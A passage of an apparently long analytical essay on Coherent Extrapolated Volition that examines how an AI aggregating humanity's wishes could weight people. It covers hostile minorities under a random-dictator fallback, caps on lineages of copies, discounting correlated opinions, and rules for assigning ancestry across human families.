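Another approach treats volitions as delegates in a parliament. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed this model for people who are unsure which moral theory is correct, and Arbital applies it to CEV. Delegates have limited influence but can concentrate it on the decisions they care about most. A small group of vegans could protect animals from a majority with little interest in hurting them.

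What the delegates can demand depends on what happens if they fail to agree. In Bostrom's original version, each would then have a random chance of becoming dictator. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that this gives enormous power to people who truly want to harm others, rather than just threaten to. Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note he added to the Arbital article in 2023.

The note supposes that 1 percent of the population would like to create Hell for everyone but themselves, and that Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. If Heaven is worth 1, Hell −100 and nothing at all 0, and everyone outside the hostile group would create Heaven, an ordinary person's expected value from the lottery is

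0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

which is slightly worse than nothing. The majority would therefore rather hand over all the world's resources than risk the lottery, as long as the hostile minority agreed not to hurt them. More generally, if the hostile share of the weight is *p* and Hell is *h* times as bad as Heaven is good, the lottery is worth 1 − *p*(1 + *h*) to everyone else.

A cap works well here if the hostile minority is a single lineage. Without a cap, a founder would need about 84 million hostile copies to make up 1 percent of the population. With a cap of 10, the copies together would have about one billionth of the total weight, and the threat of Hell would reduce the value of the lottery by about one part in eight million.

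The founder alone, however, still has a weight of 1 under any cap of at least 1. That is harmless if Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good, but the ratio could be higher. If it were above 8.3 billion, one hostile person could demand everything. A cap also doesn't reduce the weight of 84 million hostile people from separate families, and it may increase their share of the total. If they have no relatives, while everyone else belongs to large lineages and has an average weight of 1/10 after the cap, the hostile share rises from 1 percent to about 9 percent.

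Changing the fallback is a better remedy, and Yudkowsky agreed that the objection was reason enough not to start from a random dictator. If the AI did nothing when talks failed, the hostile minority could not use the prospect of Hell as leverage. Lotteries are not dangerous in themselves. The axiom of midpoint domination, which Anbarci and Sun adapt for unequal bargaining power, requires a solution to be at least as good for everyone as letting each party dictate with equal probability. In the standard version, a dictator can at most take all the gains and cannot push anyone below the fallback, whereas Cederborg's objection concerns dictators who can.

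Another possible remedy is to filter volitions by their content. Arbital describes a backup procedure for use if the project's contributors would, on reflection, reject the result of everyone's CEV. The AI would extrapolate humanity again but leave out any part of a volition that would, given unchecked power, ignore the wishes and welfare of others. This would exclude the lone hostile founder and the 84 million unrelated hostile people, and leave a large, kind family at full weight. A lineage cap would keep the hostile volitions and reduce the family's weight, but it is easier to apply because the programmers don't have to define what it means to care about others.

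### Acting only on broad agreement

CEV acts only where extrapolated volitions largely agree. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone might want the AI to stop a machine from turning them into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings, so the AI should stop the machine without intervening on toppings. Yudkowsky wanted more specific plans to require more consensus.

Suppose everyone feels equally strongly and the AI carries out a plan only if it has the support of at least 90 percent of the total weight. Yudkowsky gives no such figure. Among 8.3 billion other people, a founder would need about 75 billion copies to push through a plan that nobody else wanted, but only a little over 920 million to block one that everybody else wanted. If the rule required unanimity, the founder could block any plan alone, with or without copies or a cap.

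Copies can also take away other people's power to block. If 12 percent of humanity opposes a plan that everyone else supports, the plan fails. If a founder who supports it adds 1.7 billion like-minded copies, the opponents fall below 10 percent and the plan goes ahead, without any of them changing their mind. Under a cap of 10, the copies would add almost nothing to the total, and the opponents could still block the plan.

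The same cap also weakens a large lineage's objections to plans that would harm it. One could cap the weight behind a plan but not the weight against it, following Yudkowsky's advice to "listen carefully for 'no'." A founder with a billion copies could then halt the whole process. That might be tolerable, since Yudkowsky wanted the attempt to fail visibly and safely if humanity's volition proved too chaotic to extrapolate. But a halt would help Dr. Evil, who is losing a race and mainly needs more time.

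### Whether rival copies would cancel out

Some readers pointed out in the discussion of *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* that Dr. Evil's copies would oppose one another if each wanted to rule in person. D_Alex expected the coherent volition of the remaining 1 percent to prevail in that case. wedrifid noted that the copies are rivals if Dr. Evil wants to be the person who shapes the universe, but that every copy helps him if he only wants the universe to have a certain shape. Elithrion expected more coherence among the 99 percent who are Dr. Evil than among everyone else.

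Whether rivalry among the copies protects the rest of humanity depends on how we combine volitions. Suppose each copy wants only to rule in person, while the other 8.3 billion people agree on a different plan. If we add up utilities on a common scale, each copy's bid for power has one supporter and the common plan has 8.3 billion, so the common plan wins.

Under a rule that requires broad agreement, no copy can become ruler, but each can object to the common plan. The trillion rivals hold 99.2 percent of the weight, so they would easily block D_Alex's coherent 1 percent.

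Rivalry among the copies does not protect everyone else under Nash's solution if the parties can bargain over probabilities. The solution maximizes the product of the parties' gains, which gives each copy an equal chance of ruling and a 99.2 percent chance that one of them will. Choosing a dictator at random would select a Dr. Evil with the same probability. If each of the other people counts as a separate lineage, an equal split between lineages would cut the copies' combined chance to less than one in eight billion, whether or not the copies agree with one another.

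## Lineage as a stand-in for shared values

Dr. Evil's copies are dangerous mainly because they want the same thing. A trillion unrelated people who wanted it would be just as hard to outvote, but a lineage cap would leave them at full weight. The cap would also reduce the weight of a large family whose members agreed about nothing. Descent seems an odd thing to count by unless it is a sign of something else, and the obvious candidate is similar values, which relatives tend to have.

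One argument for a cap is that this resemblance makes relatives' volitions correlated, so they carry less independent information than the same number of strangers' volitions and should together count for less. Nobody in the 2010 thread set out the argument in full, but statisticians reason the same way about surveys and experts.

### Counting independent voices

Suppose a traveller wants to know whether a mushroom is safe to eat, and ten siblings say it is. If they all learned this from their grandmother, their ten answers are little better evidence than hers alone. The same answer from ten people in different villages would be much better evidence.

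To put a number on this, suppose that *n* people each estimate the same quantity. Their errors have a variance of σ², which measures how far a typical estimate strays, and *r* is the average correlation between two people's errors. If their errors are unrelated, *r* is 0, and if they always make the same error, *r* is 1. The average of their estimates then has an error variance of

σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*

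The average of *m* independent estimates has a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent voices:

*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With an *r* of 0.3, two siblings count as 1.5 people, ten as 2.7 and a thousand as 3.3. No family can count as more than 1/*r* people, or about 3.33 here.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies this formula, from the statistician Leslie Kish, to a panel of nine AI models. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more similarly correlated models could not have raised that number above 2.6. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) had already found that such upper bounds "tend to be remarkably low." INSEAD Knowledge says that ten similar experts may give a business no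 more information than two or three independent ones.

If errors are independent between lineages, the most accurate way to combine everyone's estimates is to give each lineage a total weight equal to its effective number. In the world of three families, with 2, 5 and 1,001 members, an *r* of 0.3 would give them 22, 32 and 47 percent of the weight. The argument therefore supports a gradual discount with a ceiling of 1/*r* on each lineage's weight, and it supports a cap of 1 only for exact copies, whose *r* is 1. Two sisters would keep a combined weight of about 1.5, rather than the 1 they would have if every lineage counted equally.

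The assumption that lineages are independent is doubtful, because unrelated people also share teachers, religions and newspapers. Similarly, in *SynthAVE* (2026), the errors of AI judges had a correlation of 0.53 within the same model family and 0.34 across different families. Capping each family's weight does not correct errors that all families share.

### Whether a volition is evidence or a claim

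The traveller cares about the siblings' answers only as evidence about the mushroom. But if the ten siblings are hungry, they need ten meals, even though they all want food for the same reason. The independence argument works only if we consult people's volitions as evidence of what is good, as the traveller consults the siblings, and not because we owe something to each person who holds one.

Theorists of voting make the same distinction. *Objective Social Choice* (2020) contrasts "subjective" social choice, which judges an outcome by people's preferences, with "objective" social choice, which treats preferences as noisy signs of an underlying truth. In *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, Conitzer (2012) asked which common voting rules pick the outcome most likely to be correct under some pattern of random error. Only some rules do if votes are independent, but without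 that restriction every rule does for some pattern of error. So treating volitions as evidence does not by itself justify a lineage cap; one also needs to know how people's errors are actually correlated.

Both views of volition appear in the discussion of *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*. Wei Dai believed that Yudkowsky wanted to extrapolate all of humanity instead of only himself because it was fair and because it was more likely to turn out well. Volitions are claims under the first reason and at least partly evidence under the second. Vladimir Nesov developed the second reason by comparing himself to "a flawed calculator, as are all the others, each in its own way." Examining many calculators might show him how to calculate correctly. But this helps only to the extent that their flaws differ, and siblings may share the same flaws.

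If volitions are claims, similarity within a group can even be a reason to give the group more weight. Suppose each country sends one delegate to a council, and the delegate casts the country's whole vote as a block. If voters decide independently, as if by tossing coins, the winning side typically leads by about 8 votes among 100 voters and by about 80 among 10,000. The larger country has a hundred times as many voters but only ten times the margin. *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting* (2012) explains that, for this reason, weights proportional to the square root of population keep the council closest to the popular vote when voters are independent.

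Now suppose a shared mood splits each country 55% to 45%. The margins are 10 and 1,000, so the larger country's delegate should have a hundred times the weight. *On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations* (2012) similarly concludes that weights proportional to population replace the square-root rule once people within a constituency are similar enough. Correlation within a family therefore moves its total weight towards *n* if volitions are claims, but towards 1 if they are evidence. CEV need not use delegates. If it counts people directly and treats their volitions as claims, each person keeps a weight of 1, however much they resemble their relatives.

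Treating volitions as evidence would also undermine much more than the weight of large families. We would have reason to give good judges more weight than bad ones, which Yudkowsky refused to do. In Kohli's tests, the best single judge matched or beat the whole panel. The dead could be as informative as the living, so we would have no reason to leave them out of the base. Mitchell Porter argued in the 2010 thread that CEV is more like working out an ethical theory from the way human minds make decisions, and wouldn't require examining very many minds. If he is right, a founder's thousand children would make little difference to the result, with or without a cap.

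Most of Yudkowsky's case for including everyone, such as his refusal to give the programmers a larger vote and his worry about provoking conflict, treats volitions as claims. Anyone persuaded by it has little reason to apply the independence argument. A compromise would discount relatives' views only on how the world as a whole should be, where those views are most like testimony, and give full weight to their wishes about their own lives. But the AI would have to separate the two kinds of wish, which may be hard when a parent wants a particular kind of world for the sake of their children.

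### How alike relatives are

The largest body of data comes from a 1986 survey of about 30,000 American adults, mostly twins and their relatives. They answered "agree," "uncertain" or "disagree" to 28 topics, such as the death penalty, school prayer and modern art. *Not by Twins Alone* (Hatemi, Hibbing and colleagues, 2010) reports the correlations for different kinds of relatives. The table averages these correlations over the 28 topics and the different combinations of sexes. The last column applies the effective-number formula to a single pair.

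| Relationship | Pairs | Average correlation | Lowest and highest | Two people count as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent and child | 13,516 | 0.23 | 0.03 to 0.52 | 1.63 |
| Siblings, not twins | 9,727 | 0.25 | 0.10 to 0.52 | 1.60 |
| Spouses | about 5,000 | 0.41 | 0.25 to 0.65 | 1.42 |
| Identical twins | 2,796 | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.70 | 1.37 |

An average correlation of 0.25 would put the ceiling for a family of siblings at 4, but the correlation varies too much by topic for one ceiling to fit them all. Brothers had a correlation of only 0.10 on pacifism, which gives a ceiling of 10, while sisters had one of 0.52 on unmarried couples living together, which gives a ceiling of 1.9.

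Spouses are a more serious problem for using descent as a stand-in for shared values. They usually have no recent ancestor in common, yet they resembled each other much more than siblings did, with a correlation of 0.65 on an index of all 28 topics. Hatemi and colleagues think this is mainly because people choose partners who already agree with them, since spouses did not grow more alike in most of the attitudes over the years. If shared values are the reason for a cap, marrying should reduce a person's weight more than having a sibling does.

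These figures probably understate how similar relatives' settled views are. About two years later, the researchers asked nearly 4,000 of the older twins the same questions again, and many gave different answers. This instability accounted for a little over a third of the variation on average. A rough correction for it raises the siblings' correlation from 0.25 to about 0.4 and lowers the ceiling from 4 to 2.5.

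In Hatemi and colleagues' model of the data, genes explained much more of the variation on most topics than parents' direct influence did. *Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes*, a study of 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were by then over 30, found a larger role for upbringing. Both parents influenced most of the seven attitudes it covered, through their genes and in other ways. The effects of the home environment were largest for political orientation and egalitarianism, and genetic effects were largest for religiousness and social liberalism.

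Hatemi, as quoted by PsyPost, has objected that researchers "simply treated parent-child correlation as evidence of parent-to-child transmission." This objection doesn't affect the independence argument, though it matters a great deal for parents who hope to pass on their values. If siblings make the same mistakes, their volitions are partly redundant whether the cause is their parents, their genes or their neighbourhood.

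Upbringing does matter for a founder with a thousand children, who could not raise them all personally. Many of the children would also be half-siblings, who inherit half as many genes in common as full siblings do. If their resemblance is also halved, their correlation would be about 0.125 and the ceiling would rise to 8.

More distant relatives would barely resemble each other. If resemblance is again proportional to shared genes, then in the line where everyone has ten children with an outside partner, the average correlation between two of the ten billion people in the tenth generation is about 1.4 in a million. Together, those ten billion count as roughly 700,000 independent people. Family traditions and religions may outlast genetic resemblance, so the true number of independent people could be much lower. Even so, the independence argument gives little support to a cap of 10 on the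 descendants of somebody who lived centuries ago.

### What extrapolation would do to the correlation

All these studies measured people's present attitudes, and nobody has measured the correlation between relatives' extrapolated volitions. It could be lower, because extrapolation should remove mistakes that relatives picked up from the same parents, or it could be higher. Hatemi and colleagues describe an earlier study of twins aged 8 to 18 in which identical and fraternal pairs were equally similar in their politics. A difference between the two kinds of twin emerged only after they had left home. If extrapolation also weakens the influence of upbringing but leaves inborn temperament intact, identical twins' volitions might stay similar while those of other siblings diverge.

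A commenter under *Ideas wanted* thought that children's politics already correlated highly with their parents', and that uploads would strengthen the correlation because they could design their copies more precisely than people can raise children. The average correlation in ordinary families is 0.23, so "highly" is an exaggeration, but a founder who could engineer the dispositions of embryos or copies might well bring *r* close to 1. A thousand children count as four people if *r* is 0.25, and as 1.1 if it is 0.9. If the cap followed the measured correlation, making the children more obedient would reduce the weight the founder gained from them.

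### Discounting similarity directly

If similarity is what matters, we could measure it and ignore descent. In the 2010 thread, one commenter suggested weighting each mind by how much it differs from those already scanned, so that all the Dr. Evils would form a cluster and together count as slightly more than one vote. The commenter saw that this would give outliers much more influence, but hoped they would cancel each other out if they lay in all directions.

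Tiiba compared this principle to an election in which each party gets one vote. Believers in Time Cube, a crank theory about the nature of days, would then have almost as much influence as the Democrats. PhilGoetz expected insane people to get a lot of weight and homogeneous cultures very little. He thought the core teachings that all Christians share might carry no more weight than one person's views, and that the same would be true for Jews and Muslims.

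This is particularly damaging for CEV, which depends on broad agreement. If the AI counted everyone who wanted to be saved from the paperclip machine as one person, a single eccentric who preferred the paperclips would have half the weight and could block the rescue, and Dr. Evil could do the same without copying himself.

Blueberry proposed merging people only if they had the same utility function, whatever their experiences. Dr. Evil's clones would then add weight only if he gave them different goals, and they would no longer all want something evil. This targets the problem more directly than a lineage cap, but he could probably get around it by giving each clone a different favourite colour. To stop him, the rule would have to merge people whose goals were merely similar, which could give a smaller say to people who had done nothing to deserve it. JoshuaZ wondered whether identical twins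 raised together should then get slightly less weight than two unrelated people raised apart. Baughn was inclined to discount similar individuals, but asked what should happen to two people on opposite sides of the world who were almost identical by accident.

Any such rule also needs a measure of distance between minds, and whoever chooses the measure can influence the result. Wei Dai raised a related objection to a proposal to extrapolate all possible human minds instead of the existing ones. Someone would have to define "human," perhaps as any mind within a certain distance of a prototype, and the choice of prototype would determine the outcome. Using the average of all existing humans as the prototype would again let Dr. Evil's copies influence the outcome.

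Even with an agreed measure, small differences between people can have large effects on their weights. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) gives a geometric example, restated here with people. A hermit differs greatly from three neighbours, who are nearly identical to one another. If we treat the neighbours as one cluster, the hermit gets 1/2 of the weight and each neighbour gets 1/6. But if two of the neighbours are closer to each other than to the third, a rule that ignores clones should treat those two as one person. They then get 1/8 each and the third neighbour gets 1/4. This holds however small the differences between the neighbours are, so a trivial change of mind could raise somebody's weight by half. A rule that ignores clones completely cannot avoid such jumps.

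Testing copies for divergence has practical problems too. A commenter under *Ideas wanted* thought that requiring a minimum percentage of divergence would be "too easy to hack." Another suggested building a representative from everyone's memories and merging the duplicates, so that copying yourself would give you almost no extra weight. Merging works against fresh copies, but it would also combine the memories of different people who had lived through the same event, such as a million survivors of a famine.

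Another idea in the 2010 thread, suggested by blogospheroid, was to give special weight to approval from people you dislike. It came from a Cory Doctorow novel in which such approval is recorded separately from approval by people you like. Copies would gain little by approving of each other, and a lone crank would gain little because few people unlike the crank would approve. The rule would weigh support for a plan without discounting anybody for having ordinary opinions. It might still be unfair to a minority whose reasonable wishes face hostility from everyone else.

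Descent has one clear advantage over similarity: people don't change lineage when they change their minds. Under a similarity discount, a woman who persuades a million strangers reduces their combined weight, since they now agree with her and with one another. Under a lineage cap, they keep their full weight, but the cap would apply if she created a million people who agreed with her. This fits the common intuition that it is legitimate to persuade people but not to manufacture supporters. However, that intuition is about who brought the supporters into existence, and it would apply even if they resembled the founder no more than strangers do. We therefore can't use it to set the size of the cap, which the correlation *r* was supposed to determine.

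## Lineage among people with two parents

A copy has one maker, so its lineage is easy to identify. A child has two parents and belongs to both of their lineages, or usually to eight if we count from its great-grandparents. The definition of a lineage cap requires each person to belong to exactly one lineage, which isn't the case in human families. A cap on families therefore needs a founding generation to count from and a rule for people who descend from several founders.

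### How soon family trees merge

Thirty-three generations back, a family tree has more than eight billion places, far more than the number of people then alive. Many ancestors must therefore appear in several places. Derrida, Manrubia and Zanette, in *On the genealogy of a population of biparental individuals*, mention the tree of the English king Edward III, in which some ancestors appear up to six times. Different people's trees also come to share ancestors.

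In the simplest model, the population always has *N* members, and each of them has two parents drawn at random from the previous generation. The statistician Joseph Chang proved in 1999 that if *N* is large, the most recent common ancestor of everyone alive lived about log₂*N* generations ago. About 1.77 log₂*N* generations back, everybody who has any living descendants is an ancestor of everyone alive. For 8.3 billion people, these figures are about 33 and 58 generations. Gravel and Steel explain in *The existence and abundance of ghost ancestors in biparental populations* (2014) that about 80 percent of the people in such a population eventually become ancestors of everyone, while the other 20 percent end up with no descendants.

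Real people mostly have children with someone nearby, which slows the merging. In 2004, Douglas Rohde, Steve Olson and Chang simulated a network of regional populations in which a few people migrated in each generation. According to Scientific American's *Humans Are All More Closely Related Than We Commonly Think*, their results put the most recent common ancestor of everyone alive between 1400 BC and AD 55, and the point at which all of us have exactly the same ancestors between 5300 and 2200 BC.

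These dates depend on migration rates that nobody knows well. The anthropologist John Hawks, in *When did humankind's last common ancestor live*, thinks the model's rates were probably too low, because ancient DNA has since revealed much movement between regions. Tasmania is the best candidate for an exception, because there is no evidence that anybody crossed the strait from Australia between about 12,000 years ago and the arrival of European ships. But the British colonised Tasmania in 1803, and after a century of disease and murder, all the remaining descendants of Aboriginal Tasmanians also had British or other foreign ancestors.

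DNA evidence supports a recent date for Europeans' shared ancestors. Ralph and Coop (2013), in *The Geography of Recent Genetic Ancestry across Europe*, found 1.9 million long stretches of DNA that pairs of people in a sample of 2,257 Europeans had inherited from the same ancestor. They concluded from the lengths of these stretches that even people from opposite ends of the continent share many ancestors from the past 1,000 years. Scientific American dates the point at which all Europeans have the same ancestors to around AD 1000, which makes Charlemagne an ancestor of everyone with European ancestry.

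A cap of 10 on Charlemagne's descendants would therefore give hundreds of millions of people the combined weight of ten people. If the founder had lived a few thousand years earlier, the lineage would include all of humanity, and the cap would have no effect because only the ratios between people's weights matter.

### Male lines, female lines and households

Many societies avoid overlapping lineages by tracing descent through one parent. Children belong only to their father's line under a male-line rule, as with many surnames, or only to their mother's under a female-line rule, so everyone is in exactly one lineage. Traced back in time, these lines also take much longer to merge than lines through both parents. According to Hawks, geneticists estimate that the most recent woman from whom everyone descends through mothers alone lived between 100,000 and 200,000 years ago.

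A single-line rule misses most of a founder's descendants. If a male founder and all his descendants each have ten children with a partner from outside the family, and half of the children are sons, the tenth generation numbers ten billion. Only about 20 million of them, or one in 512, descend from him through men alone. The others belong to other men's lines, so a cap on his line doesn't affect them. Yet his daughters' children are as closely related to him as his sons' children are, and there is no reason to expect them to share his values any less. The rule also treats brothers and sisters differently, because under a male-line cap a man's children reduce the weight of his own siblings, while a woman's children reduce the weight of her husband's siblings.

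A household rule gives the people who live together one weight to share. It requires no genealogy and works for adopted children and stepchildren. It doesn't limit a founder for long, though, because a thousand children may eventually form a thousand households. It also gives a widow who lives alone twice the weight she had while her husband was alive, although nothing about her descent has changed.

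Another option is to follow legal parentage. This determines who a child's parents are, but most children have two legal parents, so we still need a way to combine their lines.

### Dividing each founder's unit by ancestry

A fractional rule keeps both parents. Each founder gets one unit of weight, which we divide among the founder's living descendants in proportion to how much of their ancestry comes from that founder. A child gets half of its ancestry from each parent, a quarter from each grandparent and so on. If *a*ᵢⱼ is the fraction of person *i*'s ancestry that comes from founder *j*, and *A*ⱼ is the sum of these fractions over everyone alive, then person *i* has a weight of

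*w*ᵢ = Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ/*A*ⱼ

Derrida and colleagues measure ancestry in the same way. Their version of *a*ᵢⱼ is the chance of reaching a particular ancestor by climbing a person's family tree and tossing a coin at each step to choose the mother or the father.

Suppose that one couple has a single child, another couple has four, and all four founders have died. The only child inherits both parents' units and has a weight of 2. In the other family, each child inherits a quarter of each parent's unit, for a weight of 1/2. If the parents are still alive, they count as well, since all of a founder's ancestry comes from that founder. A family with two living founders and *c* children has *c* + 2 members, each with a weight of 2/(*c* + 2), so everyone has a weight of 2/3 in the smaller family and 1/3 in the larger one.

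If the only child marries one of the four siblings and they die leaving two children, each of these grandchildren has a weight of 1.25, with 1 from the couple with one child and 1/4 from the couple with four. The three surviving siblings still have 1/2 each, so the total is still 4.

If the marriage had produced four children instead of two, each child would have 0.7, and each of their three aunts and uncles would fall to 0.4. The larger branch contains more of the old couple's living ancestry, so it receives more of the couple's units. A fast-growing branch can therefore reduce its relatives' weight, as it can under an equal split. With inheritance by branch, the four children would have 0.625 each, and their aunts and uncles would keep 0.5 each.

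The weights always add up to the number of founders who have living descendants. A couple with a thousand children still has 2 units to pass on, so each child gets 0.002. The rule also treats mothers and fathers alike.

Cousin marriage needs no special treatment because it brings no extra weight into a family. A child of first cousins normally has six great-grandparents instead of eight. The two shared by the child's parents each supply a quarter of the child's ancestry, and the other four each supply an eighth. If these great-grandparents are the founders and have no other living descendants, the child has a weight of 6, compared with 8 for a child in the same position whose parents are unrelated.

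Measuring ancestry from DNA would be a mistake. As Derrida and colleagues note, each grandparent doesn't contribute exactly a quarter of a grandchild's genes, because the genes are shuffled as they are passed down. Full siblings would therefore have slightly different weights, and some founders would have no share to pass on. *Counting the genetic ancestors from source populations* repeats a well-known example, in which a descendant of the poet Robert Burns, born in 1759, probably carries some of his genes, while someone descended from Shakespeare, born in 1564, through a single line probably carries none of his. In Gravel and Steel's simulations, about 0.5 percent of the people who lived 100 generations ago were ancestors of everyone alive but had left no DNA to anyone.

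### A founder with a thousand partners

The main weakness of the fractional rule appears when a founder has children with many people. Suppose a man has one child with each of 1,000 partners, who have no other children, and all the parents have died. Each child inherits 1/1,000 of his unit and all of their mother's, for a weight of 1.001, so the children together have a weight of 1,001.

In a family with two children, each child has a weight of 1, so the founder's children each count for slightly more than an ordinary person, and the rule does not limit them. In general, if he has one child with each of *n* partners, and each partner has *k* children altogether, his children have a total weight of 1 + *n*/*k*. With 1,000 partners who have three children each, the total is about 334.

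One defense of this result is that the founder has not created any weight, because 1,000 women each contributed a unit to children who descend from them as much as from him. If the children take after both parents, their extrapolated volitions may represent the mothers as well as they represent him. This defense is reasonable if the mothers raised the children, but much weaker if the mothers were anonymous egg donors and he raised the children himself, or if he chose only women who already agreed with him.

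We could instead cap the total weight of all the founder's descendants at 1, whoever their other parents are. Each of the thousand children then gets 0.001. This closes the gap, but it also removes nearly all the weight the partners would have passed on. If a woman's only child is the founder's, that child gets 0.001, even if she never knew about his 999 other children. If she had had the child with a man who had no others, it would have had a weight of 1.

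No other way of dividing the weight can avoid this. A child has one extrapolated volition with one weight, so we can't reduce the father's part without reducing the mother's. If the total weight of the founder's descendants can't exceed 1, his thousand children must average 0.001 or less, and the mothers have no other descendants through whom their units could count.

A cap on all descendants also doesn't determine people's weights, because the capped groups overlap. Suppose Ana has a child with Boris and another with Carl, and Carl also has a child with Dora. None of them has other descendants, and each founder's descendants may have a total weight of at most 1. The three children could have 1/2 each. But maximizing the total weight would give 1 to Boris's child, 1 to Dora's and nothing to the child of Ana and Carl, who shares a cap with each of the others.

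The table compares the rules when every line or household has a weight of 1. The last two columns show the total weight of a thousand children who all have the same father or the same mother, and whose other parents have no other children. A woman could have that many by using surrogates.

| Rule | An only child | Each of four siblings | 1,000 children of one man | 1,000 children of one woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
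| Male line | 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Female line | 1 | 1/4 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Household, if each child lives alone | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fractional | 2 | 1/2 | 1,001 | 1,001 |
| Cap on all descendants | 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |

Only the cap on all descendants limits both founders. A male-line or female-line rule limits one of them and gives the other's children the same weight as a thousand unrelated people.

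Having several partners does seem to have increased people's share of later generations, though far less dramatically. *The long-lasting legacy of reproduction* (Young, Chesterton and colleagues, 2023) uses family records from two Swiss parishes to estimate how much people born between 1575 and 1735 contributed to the local population of 1990. The largest contributions came from men whose first wives died at around the age of menopause and who then married younger women. One man accounted for 0.6 percent of the gene pool of his parish, Linthal, compared with an average of 0.1 percent among people who still had local descendants. Linthal had about 1,000 to 2,600 inhabitants from the eighteenth to the twentieth century, so his contribution was equivalent to 6 to 16 people. If we measured lineages by ancestry, a cap of 10 might not have affected even him.

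### Adopted children, donors and unknown parents

Suppose the couple with four children gives one of them up for adoption by a childless couple. If we apply the fractional rule to birth parents, all four children keep a weight of 1/2, and nobody inherits the adoptive parents' units. If we apply it to legal parents, the adopted child has a weight of 2, and the other three have 2/3 each.

The better choice depends on the reason for having a cap. If the aim is to stop people from creating supporters, the cap should count birth parents, because adoptive parents haven't brought anybody into existence. If the aim is to discount shared values, the parents who raise a child matter too, since upbringing influences some political attitudes. A drawback of the legal rule is that a couple who adopted a thousand orphans would reduce each orphan's weight to 0.002, although the world's population had not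 grown.

Sperm donation separates the rules even further. Suppose that a donor fathers one child in each of a thousand families, and that the couples have no other children. Each child's weight would then be

- 0.001 under a male-line rule that follows genes;
- 1 under a male-line rule that follows legal parentage;
- 1.001 under a fractional rule that follows genes;
- 2 under a fractional rule that follows legal parentage.

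The same child could therefore have 2,000 times as much weight under one rule as under another. Legal parentage seems fairer to the families, who may not know how many others used the same donor. It would also give full weight to the children of a founder who donated sperm in order to have a thousand descendants.

A rule based on genes ignores a surrogate unless she also supplied the egg. A female-line rule based on birth would place a founder's thousand children in the lines of the thousand surrogates who bore them. Where the law treats the surrogate as the mother until a court transfers parenthood, a newborn's lineage under a rule based on legal parenthood would depend on whether the count came before or after the transfer.

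Sometimes nobody knows who a parent was. Even in the family tree built from the unusually complete Swiss archive, 8,667 of the 44,967 people, nearly one in five, have no recorded parents. A child with an unknown father could receive the average share a parent passes on, which is 1/2 when couples have two children each. A foundling with two unknown parents would then have a weight of 1. This is better than counting the father as nothing, which would penalise the child for a gap in the records, or treating him as a man with no other children, which would give the child his whole unit and make it an advantage not to know him.

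Childless founders keep their unit while they live, but nobody inherits it under the fractional rule. Nieces and nephews can't, because the rule ignores everyone before the founding generation and so treats siblings in that generation as unrelated. Many units would be lost this way. Of the people Young and colleagues studied, 73 percent had no descendants in their parish by 1990, though some of the missing lines had moved elsewhere. Murphy's *Tracing very long-term kinship networks using SOCSIM* similarly found, in a simulation, that about three quarters of people born in the past have no living descendants, mainly because they died too young to have children. To preserve the founders' total, we could divide the lost units equally among everyone alive, which would also make people's weights more equal.

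### How the founding date changes which families are large

A family that looks large when we count from the parents may look small when we count from the great-grandparents. Suppose Tom is one of ten siblings, and their eight great-grandparents have no other living descendants. Mary is an only child, but each of her great-grandparents has 50 living great-grandchildren. In both families, everyone in the generations between has died.

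If the parents are the founders, Tom has a weight of 2/10, or 0.2, and Mary has 2, which is ten times as much. If the great-grandparents are the founders, Tom shares their eight units with nine siblings and has 0.8. Mary gets 1/50 of each great-grandparent's unit, or 0.16 altogether, which is a fifth of Tom's weight. Neither they nor their parents did anything to cause this change.

Young and colleagues' data suggest that such reversals would be common. The number of children people had explained only 28 percent of the variation in their contribution to the population about ten generations later, while the number of grandchildren explained 57 percent. We therefore can't tell which founders will have large lineages just from how many children they had.

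The fractional rule turns back into the headcount rule if the founding date is early enough, so an earlier date doesn't make it steadily stricter. In Derrida and colleagues' model of random mating, the family trees of two people in a population of a million have almost nothing in common until about 13 generations back. Over the 14 generations before that, they become almost identical, with the same ancestors in the same proportions. Some founders contribute much more than others, but each contributes the same amount to everybody. If we count from a generation before that point, all living people inherit the same fraction of every founder's unit and so have the same weight.

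People with all the same ancestors may still descend from them in very different proportions. Rohde estimated in a 2003 simulation that a modern Japanese person gets 88.4 percent of their ancestry from people who lived in Japan in 5000 BC and only 0.00049 percent from people who lived in Norway. A typical Norwegian gets over 92 percent from Norway. With a founding date that early, the fractional rule would give families within a country nearly the same weight per person, but the weights would differ between countries. Suppose two isolated countries each had a million founders who left descendants, and now have 10 million and 100 million inhabitants. Each person would have a weight of 0.1 in the smaller country and 0.01 in the larger one.

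A cap meant to restrain fast-growing families would then mostly restrain fast-growing nations, and the choice of date would determine which ones. A reader of *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* raised the same objection to using an old population as the extrapolation base.

The most practical choice is to treat everyone alive when the rule begins as a founder, since this only requires records of later births. But if a grandmother, her daughter and her granddaughter are all alive on the starting day, each becomes a founder with her own unit. When the grandmother dies, the fractional rule would divide her unit between two descendants who already have one each, so families whose elders were still alive on the starting day would gain weight. To prevent this, we could ignore all family ties that existed before the rule began. The grandmother's unit would then go only to descendants born later,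 such as a great-grandchild, and would lapse if there were none.

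## Design lineages: engineered children, uploads and AI models

Human lineages overlap because everyone has two parents, but beings made to a design may have one parent, many or none. A design lineage consists of the beings made from one template, and one being descends from another by design if somebody made it by copying or altering the other's pattern. Cloned children, copies of an upload and new versions of an AI model all descend this way, but it isn't obvious whom to treat as their founder.

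### Source, template and commissioner

An engineered child, upload or AI model has at least three candidates for its ancestor: the source, which supplied material such as cells or a brain scan; the template, which is the pattern the maker copied; and the commissioner, who ordered the creation. In an ordinary family, the parents supply the material and decide to have the child, and there is no template, so there is no need to choose between candidates.

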